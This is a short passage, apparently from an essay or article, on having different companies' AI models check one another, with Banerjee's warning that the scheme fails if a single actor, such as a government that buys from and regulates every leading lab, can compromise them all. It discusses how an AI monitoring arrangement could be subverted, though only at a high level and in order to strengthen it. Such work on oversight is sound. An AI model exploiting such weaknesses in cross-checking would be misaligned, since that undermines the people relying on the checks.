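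Having different companies' models check one another would not depend on anyone reporting, but Banerjee warns that it could fail if one actor could compromise every leading company. A foreign spy service would find that difficult, but a government that buys from and regulates all of them might not need to break into any. The evaluator could reduce this danger by including models whose makers do not depend on government contracts.
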